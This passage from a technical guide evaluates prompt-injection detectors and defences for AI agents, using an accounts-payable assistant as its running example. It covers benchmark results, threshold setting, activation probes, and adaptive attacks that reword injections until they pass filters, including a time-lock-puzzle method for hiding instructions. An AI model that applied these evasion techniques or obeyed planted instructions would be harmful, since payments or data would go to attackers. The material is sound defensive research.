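A detector flags a text when its score passes a threshold, which the developer can change. A low threshold catches more injections but flags more harmless text. A detection rate (the share of injected texts flagged) therefore means little without the false-positive rate (the share of harmless texts flagged) at the same threshold. On tool results from the AgentDojo benchmark, for example, Liu found that PIGuard caught 73.1% of injections at its default threshold but flagged 20.0% of harmless results. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless results, it caught 2.1% of injections.

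Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a random injected text scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. PIGuard's AUROC in this test was 0.83, yet it missed 98% of injections at the stricter threshold. This happened because PIGuard gives some harmless results, such as the password confirmation mentioned earlier, the highest possible score, so a threshold strict enough to let them through also lets through almost every attack.

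### How Liu tested the detectors

Most published comparisons test detectors on collections of prompts, but an agent's detector mainly scores the records, lists and short confirmations that tools return. To get tool results with reliable labels, Liu used AgentDojo, which includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its 97 tasks. Liu ran those calls with no attack and no language model, which produced 339 results that were certain to be harmless.

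To get injected results, Liu planted published attacks wherever AgentDojo allows them and ran the same calls again. Liu labelled a result as injected if it differed from the same call's result in the clean run. Liu had first searched each result for the attack text, but AgentDojo breaks long text into new lines, so the search labelled every result containing one particular multi-line attack as harmless. A team that builds its own test could easily make the same mistake.

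Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Its 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless results. Liu planted attacks in product names, which a marketplace seller would write. The third benchmark, BIPIA, tests how models handle documents and has no agent. It inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

The study covered fifteen detectors, from 2023 classifiers to 2026 models built for agents, and the two general-purpose judges described earlier.

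### Results on three benchmarks

The second column below gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks in which the detector flagged at least one result at its default threshold. Liu counts such a task as blocked. The other columns give detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
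| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
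| Judge, Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

No detector did well on all three benchmarks. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Even between the two agent benchmarks, a detector's rank on one poorly predicted its rank on the other. Prismor fell from 72.2% on one to 15.2% on the other, while Sheltron rose from 20.1% to 95.2%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) also found that the best detector changed with the test set.

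False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that flagged many harmless results on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too. But a low false-positive rate on ordinary prose did not guarantee a low rate on these benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo results and 66.9% of harmless τ-bench results.

Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 make a reasonable shortlist. All four caught more than half the injections on both agent benchmarks and had very few false alarms. The two judges caught 54 to 78% on those benchmarks, less than the best small classifiers, and each needs a call to a much larger model for every result.

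The exact percentages are less reliable than the broad pattern. Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless results used to measure the detector. This makes every detector look better than it would in use, where a company has to choose its threshold in advance. The AgentDojo test also had only 585 harmless results, so about six of them determined each threshold. For the Llama judge, a few harmless results with high scores made the threshold so unstable that the 95% interval around its 55.3% ran from 26.6% to 75.2%.

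### How training data affects the scores

Liu could examine the training data of two detectors, PIGuard and Horizon-Labs. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including emails and tables with attacks already inserted. Liu tested it only on BIPIA attacks absent from this data, and it caught 95.1% of them. However, the test inputs closely resembled the training inputs because the same generator produced both.

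PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Training on an attack's wording didn't help PIGuard detect it within unfamiliar text. It caught 52.1% of the results containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the results containing one of the other nine.

By contrast, Horizon-Labs led both agent benchmarks. Its training data contained none of the attack texts that Liu searched for, but it did include injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. Two audits aren't enough to establish this for all fifteen detectors, and the search would have missed paraphrased attacks. But the PIGuard comparison is good evidence because only the attack text varied.

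A benchmark score can therefore mislead a buyer even if nobody cheated. Liu cites a 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai that used BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively. A team that relied on this result and ran PIGuard at its default threshold on an agent like those in AgentDojo would have blocked most of the agent's harmless tasks. Before relying on a published score, a developer should check whether the detector's training data came from the benchmark that produced the score.

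### Markup and false alarms

Formatting explains many of the false alarms. HTML tables, badges and links on software projects' description pages often triggered PIGuard. Once Liu had stripped this markup, PIGuard's false-positive rate was 5.6%, down from 24.6%, and the rate for ProtectAI v2 was 4.2%, down from 9.8%. Sheltron accepts a label stating where a text came from. When Liu labelled τ-bench results as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false-positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

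These changes take almost no effort, but they don't make an unsuitable detector effective. After Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo results, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate. The Sheltron label even reduced detection on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1% at the same false-positive rate.

### Injections that most detectors missed

BIPIA sorts its attacks by purpose, and most detectors missed entire categories. The hardest to detect were task-irrelevant injections, which are instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of them and Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 39%. No other detector or judge whose results Liu broke down by category caught more than 20%.

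The detectors differed in which other attacks they missed. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that change how a model answers the user's question, for example by making it reply in code, but only 16% of one group of programming attacks. The Qwen judge caught 61% of those programming attacks and 1% of the attacks that change the answer. The difference may come from the judge's prompt, which was about unwanted actions, but Liu tried only one prompt.

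Injections that contain no instruction are even harder to detect. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real resumes and found hidden injections in about 1%. More than 90% of these injections contained no command, only concealed text such as extra skills or invented experience. A Prompt Guard detector caught five of the 100 injected resumes in a test set. Zhang and colleagues did much better by comparing the text a program extracts with what a reader sees on the page. That comparison wouldn't catch the note about new bank details, because the note is in plain view.

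Detectors usually give very low scores to the injections they miss. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested ProtectAI v2 and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 on several kinds of attack at a fixed threshold. The share of attacks they missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but the average injection probability they gave the missed attacks was always 1% or less. Lowering the threshold slightly, or asking an employee to review scores just below it, would therefore catch few of the missed attacks.

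Liu used only static attacks, so the detection rates are upper bounds. Both agent benchmarks are simulations with tidy records, and the study didn't include commercial detection services.

### Probes that learn the shape of the conversation

Probes, which read the agent's internal activations, seem to score much better. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on AgentDojo attacks and applications absent from their training data. A probe on a small open model could also score conversations from other models about as well as those models' own probes. A company that uses a commercial model might therefore run a small open model beside it as a detector.

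Kale and Vishwanath showed in October 2026 that a program can get such scores without reading the text. They trained a simple classifier on seven numbers, such as the number of messages in the conversation and the length of the latest tool result. In the usual test, it scored 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. It could do this because the harmless examples came from other points in the attacked conversations. AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable points and make the tool result longer, so position and length were enough to tell the two groups apart.

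Kale and Vishwanath tested what ordinary probes had learned in six open models. They took moments just after an agent had read an injection and replaced only the injected text. They also trained new probes with matched negatives, meaning harmless examples from the same moments and harmless text in the attack's formatting. The table gives the median share flagged at the default threshold, in applications the probes had trained on.

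| Text in the injection's place | Should a probe flag it? | Standard probe | Probe trained with matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | no | 80% | 17% |
| A harmless notice in the attack's formatting | no | 98% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | no | 90% | 33% |
| The attacker's request without its formatting | yes | 98% | 96% |

The standard probes detected something about injections, since they usually scored a moment higher with the attack than without it. But their scores also depended on the moment itself and on the formatting. The new probes also used a different kind of classifier, but changing the classifier alone left most of the false alarms, so most of the improvement came from the training examples. The fix worked less well in new applications, where the new probes flagged only 58% of the unformatted attacker requests, compared with 95% for the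 standard probes.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) had given an earlier warning in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, a small study of one web agent. When the injection was in text, four numbers, including the change in prompt length, separated attacked pages from clean ones perfectly, while the probes scored 0.71 and 0.77. Dong and colleagues responded by showing that larger training sets narrowed the gap between training and test scores, and that a probe reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks. This makes it less likely that the probe relies on a quirk of one training set, but held-out data can't expose a shortcut that also works on that data. If injections lengthen the results in every benchmark, a probe that measures length will score well on all of them. The matched comparison is more convincing because it removes those cues.

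A strict threshold greatly reduces the number of tool results that standard probes flag, but they then miss more attacks than probes with matched negatives. At the default threshold, the standard probes would send a median of 315,000 of every million tool results to a slower second check, compared with 74,000 for the probes with matched negatives. With thresholds that flagged 1% of normal results in the training applications, both kinds sent about 20,000. At those thresholds, the standard probes caught 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the probes with matched negatives caught 95%.

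### When attacks are rare

Suppose the accounts assistant reads 10,000 tool results, of which 10 contain an injection. A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate catches 8 injections and misses 2. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless results. Only 8 of its roughly 108 flags, or about 7%, are correct.

The general formula, with *b* for the share of results that are injected, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, is:

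share of flags that are correct = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In its example, a small site logs a million entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms if most were false.

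Nobody knows how often attackers target a particular company's accounts assistant, but measurements elsewhere suggest a range. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 124,000. This is a lower bound because they searched only for known phrases. The table applies the same detector to three rates of attack.

| Share of texts injected | Injections caught per 10,000 texts | Harmless texts flagged | Flags that are correct |
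|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, as in the resumes | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000, as in the example above | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 1 in 124,000, as on the web pages | 0.06 | 100 | 0.06% |

The resume study shows that a high detection rate isn't enough to make a detector useful. In a sample of 10,000 resumes, 100 of which contained injections, a detector called DataSentinel caught 87. But it flagged so many harmless resumes that only 0.9% of its flags were correct, which is no better than picking resumes at random.

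Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than catching a few extra attacks does. If a stricter threshold cut the false-positive rate in the accounts example to 0.1% and the detection rate to 60%, the detector would catch 6 injections and raise about 10 false alarms, so 38% of its flags would be correct. But it would miss 4 injections instead of 2. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a flag triggers, since a false alarm is a bigger problem when an employee has to investigate it than when the application removes an invoice note.

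### From false alarms to blocked tasks

False alarms add up across the results in a task, as they do across the windows of a long text. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless results and its errors are independent. In a task with 20 harmless results, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If every flag stops the task, the assistant will fail about 18% of harmless tasks of this size.

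A developer can also start from the share of blocked tasks that the company will accept. To keep that share at 2% with 20 results per task, the detector needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

A detector's errors are correlated, because one that wrongly flags a format will do so repeatedly. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo results. At the average of 3.5 results per task, independent errors would have blocked about 70% of tasks, but only 59.8% were blocked. Some of that difference arises because tasks vary in length. Counting blocked tasks directly is safer than calculating them from the rate per result.

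### Setting the threshold on the agent's own results

A threshold that works on one collection of text may fail on another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are users' own attempts to make a model break its safety rules. They used 200 prompts from a curated collection to set thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. One detector then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the model it protected.

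Kale and Vishwanath found that a poorly chosen threshold can also let attacks through. They trained a simple text classifier with matched negatives and tried it in new applications. It caught 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent when they kept the threshold from the training applications, and 87% when they set the threshold using the new application's own harmless results.

A small change in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate. For one type of jailbreak on Llama-2, detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A developer should therefore compare detection rates over a range of thresholds before choosing one.

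The number of harmless examples also affects how accurately a developer can set the threshold. *PVDetector* (2026) describes a common practice of using 100 harmless samples to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. If one of the 100 may exceed the threshold, its value depends only on the second-highest score. The true false-positive rate would then average about 2% and would exceed 4.7% one time in twenty. Confirming a lower rate takes far more data. Even if a detector flags none of 3,000 harmless results, the developer can only be 95% confident that its true false-positive rate is below about 0.1%.

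Setting the threshold per task avoids the problem of dependent errors. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a system for spotting groups of agents that scout a web service together, uses a rule that suits this purpose. The developer takes the highest score in each of *n* harmless tasks and sorts them from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*), rounded up, where *a* is the acceptable share of harmless tasks blocked. With 499 tasks and a limit of 2%, this is position 490, the tenth-highest score. A new harmless task has at most a 2% chance of exceeding it if new tasks resemble the old ones.

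### A test procedure

The accounts team could choose its detector and threshold as follows.

1. Collect harmless results from the assistant's own tools. The team can replay correct tool calls in a test copy of the invoice system, as Liu did, or use logged results that employees have checked. The set should include error messages, every language the suppliers write in and busy periods such as the end of the month. The team should keep the results grouped by task and prepare them exactly as the live system does.
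2. Plant test injections in the places outsiders control, such as notes and email bodies. Some should try to trigger a different tool, some should change an input such as the account number, and some should ask for an unrelated job. The team can label the results by comparing them with the clean run. It should also plant harmless text that looks suspicious, such as "Please ignore our previous invoice."
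3. Divide the material into two halves, one for setting thresholds and one for testing. All results from one task belong in the same half. If the team trains or adjusts a detector, it should also keep some attack wordings out of that work and use them only in the test.
4. Decide what share of harmless tasks the detector may block. The answer can differ by route. The company might accept 5% for invoice notes, because the payment goes ahead without them, but only 1% for emails, because each flag there costs an employee's time.
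5. Set each detector's threshold on the first half with the rule above. If too many harmless tasks contain a result with the highest possible score, no threshold will work and the team can drop that detector.
6. Freeze the thresholds and run the second half. *SearchInject* (2026), a defence for search results, does the same and warns that even a carefully chosen threshold doesn't guarantee the intended rate on new samples. With a 2% limit set on 499 tasks, anywhere from 3 to 20 blocked tasks in the next 500 would be ordinary chance. The team should record the detection rate separately for each kind of injection, because an average could hide a kind that the detector never catches.
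7. Choose the detector that catches the most dangerous injections within the limit. For the accounts assistant, those are the ones that move money or send company emails. A detector that misses nearly all of them isn't worth its false alarms, however well it does on the others.
8. Repeat the test whenever a tool, a result format, the text preparation or the detector's version changes. The harmless results need collecting again too, since a new invoice system could change the scores even if no supplier writes anything different. Between tests, a sudden change in the share of results flagged each day is a reason to run the procedure early.

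## Why screening catches only the obvious attempts

The test procedure above measures a detector against attacks that the accounts team wrote in advance. A detector that does well on it will stop many real attempts, but three problems remain:

- An attacker can reword a text until it passes.
- A false statement can have exactly the same wording as a true one.
- Some requests tell the agent to do whatever an outside text asks, so an attack looks like part of the job.

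### Attackers who revise their text

In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly revises the attack to get past a particular defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with such attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against spotlighting, for example, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive ones more than 95%.

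Four of the 12 defences were detectors. The researchers attacked them with a search program in which a language model rewrote the text after each attempt. The program used the detector's score and flag to check whether each new wording had helped. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's commercial Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. PIGuard may have done better partly because it flags so much text of every kind.

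Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who produced 123 successful injections even in the strictest setting. On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants between them beat every scenario.

When researchers combined several detectors, their attacks still got past all of them and the agent's own model. ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard and PIGuard are all small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, so they probably miss many of the same attacks. Extra detectors also add false alarms.

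Nasr and colleagues gave these attackers unusually good access and a lot of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether an attacker could break each defence at all. A supplier attacking the accounts assistant wouldn't normally see a detector's score. But every detector in the test except Model Armor is a public model, so an attacker who guessed which one the company used could score drafts on their own copy.

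*AutoDojo* gives its attacker much less information. The attacker doesn't know which defence the agent has, sees no scores and learns only which attempts succeed. This is realistic for a redirected payment, since the thief can see whether the money arrives. A language model uses those results to reword the attack over a small, fixed number of rounds. The table gives results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, across 389 test cases. DataFilter is a language model trained to delete injected instructions and keep the rest of the text.

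| Defence | Attack success rate, static attack | Attack success rate, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |

PIGuard stopped every static attack in *AutoDojo*, but more than a quarter of the adaptive ones succeeded. That was about half the success rate without a defence, though the agent also completed a third fewer ordinary tasks. Prompt Guard barely helped against either kind of attack, whereas Liu found that Prompt Guard 2 caught most AgentDojo injections. *AutoDojo* scored text one sentence at a time, which may partly explain the difference.

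The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the static one against the undefended agent, so an attacker who tried both could do better than the results in either column.

The accounts team can make it harder for attackers to refine their wording by giving outsiders no feedback. An automatic notice that an invoice note was rejected as suspicious would show an attacker which wordings fail. A neutral confirmation that the invoice has arrived doesn't reveal whether the note was flagged. The team could also have an employee look at any supplier whose notes the detector flags repeatedly. Attackers would then risk discovery each time they tested a wording on the live system, though not if they tested it on a private copy of the detector.

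### True and false statements with the same wording

In its March 2026 post on agent design, OpenAI discusses "AI firewalls", which sit between an agent and the outside world and try to separate injections from ordinary text. It says these systems don't usually catch well-developed attacks that resemble social engineering, because spotting such an attack amounts to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

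The quiet invoice note shows why. Suppose that in one year 20 suppliers really do change banks and write to say so, and that criminals send two false notices copied from genuine ones. Only the names and account numbers differ, and nothing about an account number shows who owns it. A detector that reads only the text has no basis for scoring the false notices higher. For this kind of text, therefore:

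detection rate ≈ false-positive rate

Any threshold low enough to catch both false notices will also flag all 20 genuine ones. Training the detector on more examples won't help, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two groups.

More context would help a detector only if it included the right fact. A detector that knew the sender's usual address could catch a crude impersonation, but not a criminal who had broken into the supplier's email account. It would need to know whether the supplier has really changed banks, which a phone call can settle.

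Many injections aren't pure lies, however, and their wording may reveal the attack. A careful judge model could notice a request to send personal data to an unfamiliar website, for example. OpenAI's claim also rests on its experience, and the post gives no detection rates. The *AutoDojo* results suggest that screening has real limits but still helps, since PIGuard roughly halved the success of the adaptive attack.

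Nasr and colleagues also found that many of the texts that got past the detectors in their tests were not obviously harmful and showed no clear intention to override the user. A detector could have caught them only by flagging many more harmless texts.

### A mathematical limit on fast filters

A filter can also fail because it has less computing time than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this for filters on user prompts. Its main theorem concerns a generator that writes a wide variety of harmless prompts, and it assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are coded messages that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve.

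Under that assumption, there is a model *M′* and an attacker *G′* whose prompts can make *M′* produce harmful output. For every filter *F* that runs significantly faster than *M′*:

P(*F* flags a prompt from *G′*) ≈ P(*F* flags a prompt from *G*)

The first probability is the detection rate and the second is the false-positive rate. They are about equal, as they were for the bank notices, but for a different reason. The prompts contain evidence of the attack, but the filter is too slow to find it.

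In outline, the proof works like this:

1. A language model writes text by making a random choice at each word.
2. The attacker replaces those random choices with a time-lock puzzle that conceals an instruction. To a fast filter, the text looks like the generator's ordinary output.
3. The target model works backwards from the words to the choices, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the puzzle from random choices.

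The theorem shows that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that any model on sale behaves this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be contrived. They also prove versions in which the filter is allowed to run for as long as the model, or longer, but in those the attacker relies on a secret or public key built into the model. An ordinary model reading an invoice note would not solve a cryptographic puzzle and obey the answer, so the result doesn't predict how often Prompt Guard will fail on the accounts assistant.

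Nobody can prove that a fast filter with no access to a model's internals will protect every possible model. A more ordinary version of the problem arises whenever the agent can interpret text that its detector can't. If the accounts assistant can process Finnish and its detector was trained mainly on English, a supplier could get a hostile note past the detector by writing it in Finnish, without any cryptography.

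Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters outside the model. Probes read the agent's own activations, so the theorem doesn't cover them. A probe can use work the agent has already done, including translating the Finnish note, but it still can't determine whether a bank account belongs to the supplier.

### Requests that hand over the decision

Some requests give an attacker more room than others. *AutoDojo* sorts tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content.

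| Type of request | Example for the accounts assistant | What outside text decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | "Pay invoice 2041, for 1,840 euros, to the account on file." | nothing |
| Parameter-open | "Pay the bill in this supplier's email." | the amount and perhaps the account |
| Action-open | "Do what the supplier's email asks." | which action to take, and all its details |

A note that gives a new account number contradicts what the employee said in the first request, so the agent has a reason to ignore it and ordinary code can detect the mismatch. An email asking for a payment to a new account doesn't contradict anything in the last request, so the attacker can present the payment as ordinary business.

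This made a large difference in the June 2026 version of *AutoDojo*. The table again covers GPT-4o-mini, and its last column combines fully specified and parameter-open tasks.

| Defence | Static attack, action-open tasks | Adaptive attack, action-open tasks | Adaptive attack, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 85.7% | 48.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 64.3% | 23.6% |
| ProtectAI | 11.9% | 57.1% | 10.4% |
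| DataFilter | 9.5% | 64.3% | 29.7% |

PIGuard stopped all the static attacks on action-open tasks, but nearly two-thirds of the adaptive ones succeeded. In a later revision of the paper, the adaptive success rate is 54.2% for action-open tasks and 17.3% for fully specified tasks. The exact rates are uncertain because the June version had only six action-open tasks, which gave 42 test cases. The gap between the two groups of tasks was smaller or absent on models that resisted injection well. On GPT-5.4-mini with PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in about 5% of cases for both groups.

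A company can often avoid action-open requests by splitting them into two steps. First, the assistant reads the supplier's email, with its payment and email tools switched off, and lists what the supplier wants. The employee then chooses from the list and gives a specific instruction, such as paying invoice 2041 to the account on file. The second step should start a new conversation, so the email is no longer in the context. This takes the employee about a minute and leaves the decision to someone who can phone the supplier to check.

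### How well current models resist

If an injection gets past the detector, the agent may still ignore it. Newer models do this much more often than GPT-4o-mini. In *AutoDojo*, the static attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, even with no defence.

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives results from an attack program made by the security firm Gray Swan. The program had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. A later card, for Claude Fable 5.1, gives results from the same test. All the results below are for models that reason before they act, and "probes" means Anthropic's additional checks on tool results.

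| Card | Model | Successful attempts, without → with probes | Scenarios beaten at least once, without → with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | 2.68% → 0.39% | 27 → 11 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |

In the first card, only about one attempt in 180 succeeded against Opus 5, but the attacker eventually succeeded in a third of the scenarios. A company that expects persistent attackers should look at the share of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeds.

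Opus 5 also did worse in the later card, although the attack program and the number of scenarios were the same. One possible reason is that the later test let safety classifiers send some requests to the older and weaker Opus 4.8, as they do in Anthropic's products.

Fable 5.1 did badly on this test but best on a different one, Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks collected from human competitions. An attacker using those attacks would succeed within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% of the time against Opus 5. The rate was 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most models. As with detectors, a single score is weak evidence of how a model will handle a particular job.

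Models have quickly become better at resisting attacks. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a similar test in July, Gray Swan's program succeeded against Opus 5 in only one of 14 scenarios.

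These tests are in some ways harsher than real life. Anthropic points out that a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of discovery. But the tests are also milder in one way, because Gray Swan trained its coding attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. The results therefore don't show what would have happened if it had revised its attacks against Opus 5 and the probes together. The lack of revision probably explains part of the contrast with the 90% success rates that Nasr and colleagues reported.

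In the Opus 5 card's tests of agents that use a web browser, 3.70% of prompt injection attempts succeeded without safeguards. With auto mode on, none succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented as a possible breakthrough. That result depends on auto mode as well as the model. Even if attacks could work in up to about 2% of similar scenarios, a test of 129 could plausibly find no successes. In August 2026, Four Signals' *Prompt Injection in Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* listed an outside report of prompt injection against that combination of model and mode.

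Resistance to injection also depends on how the text arrives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that resistance got worse for text that staff paste in themselves. When an employee pastes a supplier's email into the request, it arrives as a user message. Having the assistant fetch the email with `read_email` would be safer, because it would then arrive as a tool result and pass through the usual checks.

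Buyers should also check which kind of injection a published figure covers. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), few attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded directly through the chat, but more succeeded through tools and outside content.

### What a detector still adds

Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested but still consider detectors useful. Detectors block some unsophisticated attempts and are fairly easy to deploy. A small classifier costs little to run, and a company can add one without changing its model.

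Crude attempts seem to be common. Most of the web injections that Khodayari and colleagues found came from a few templates, although their method favoured familiar wordings. An attacker who plants the same text on thousands of pages, hoping that some agent will obey it, has little reason to tailor it to one company. Detectors are well suited to stopping this kind of attack.

A detector also compounds with a resistant model. For an attack to do harm, it has to get past each layer:

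P(harm) = P(the text passes the detector) × P(the agent obeys a text that passed) × P(the software allows the action)

Suppose the software allows any action the agent tries to take, so a malicious note succeeds if it passes the detector and persuades the agent. In this invented example, a crude note has a 5% chance of passing and then a 2% chance of persuading the agent, so it succeeds 0.1% of the time. A tailored note might have a 90% chance of passing and a 30% chance of persuading the agent, so it succeeds 27% of the time. The detector cuts the crude note's success rate from 2% to 0.1%, but the tailored note's only from 30% to 27%.

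A team estimating how often attacks get past a detector and then succeed against the agent has to measure the success rate on texts that passed the detector, because those texts may be unusually persuasive. Multiplying the detector's average miss rate by the average success rate of attacks on the agent assumes that the two are unrelated, and an attacker who revises against both will make that assumption false.

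Anthropic's results show that combining layers helps. Probes reduced the number of successful coding attacks by about 70 to 85% for the models in the table above, but for Claude Mythos 5 the attack success rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%.

False alarms are a daily burden, so a detector is worth keeping only if it passes the accounts team's own false-alarm test and nobody relaxes the other controls because of it.

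### Limiting what the agent can do

The company can set only the last factor in the formula to zero for a particular harm. If `pay_invoice` accepts only the account on file, it will refuse any other account, however many times the attacker revises the note.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and some lies will work, so the worker's employer limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI recommends placing an agent under the same controls as a person in its position.

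It also separates an attack into a source, through which the attacker influences the agent, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. For the accounts assistant, the sources are invoice notes and emails, and the sinks are `pay_invoice` and `send_email`. The assistant must read supplier text to do its job, so the company has to control the sinks.

| Action | Limit | What a hostile text could still cause |
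|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | only the account on file and the amount on the purchase order | early payment of a genuine bill |
| Change the account on file | the assistant has no tool for this, and an employee phones the supplier first | an unnecessary phone call |
| Read records | only those of the supplier in the current task | disclosure of that supplier's own records |
| Send an email | an employee approves any message that leaves the company | a misleading message to a colleague |

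The limit on reading matters because the attacker may be a genuine supplier. A rule that let the assistant email any address on file would also let it send one supplier's prices to another. A related control in OpenAI's ChatGPT, called Safe Url, is designed to detect when the assistant would pass information from a conversation to a third party. The software then either shows the user the information and asks them to confirm, or blocks the transfer.

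These limits don't require the software to judge whether an action is harmful in general. Ball and colleagues also proved that filters on a model's output can fail, even when the filter has more computing time than the model. But their result concerns outputs whose harm is hard to assess, and they note that a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. These limits are closer to the easy case, since the software only has to do something like check an account number against a list.

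*AutoDojo* includes two defences that limit actions automatically, Progent and DRIFT. Each uses a language model to predict which tool calls the user's request should need, then blocks departures from that plan. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 6.4% against DRIFT, compared with 28.0% against PIGuard. Progent reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed only slightly, from 66.7% to 63.2%, but DRIFT reduced it to 49.1%.

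Progent and DRIFT also resisted the adaptive attack on action-open tasks, where it succeeded 9.5% of the time against Progent and 2.4% against DRIFT. When a request mentions no payment, the plan usually contains only actions that read information, so the software blocks a payment however the attacker words the email. This restriction also stops the agent from doing the legitimate things an email asks for, so the employee has to authorise them separately.

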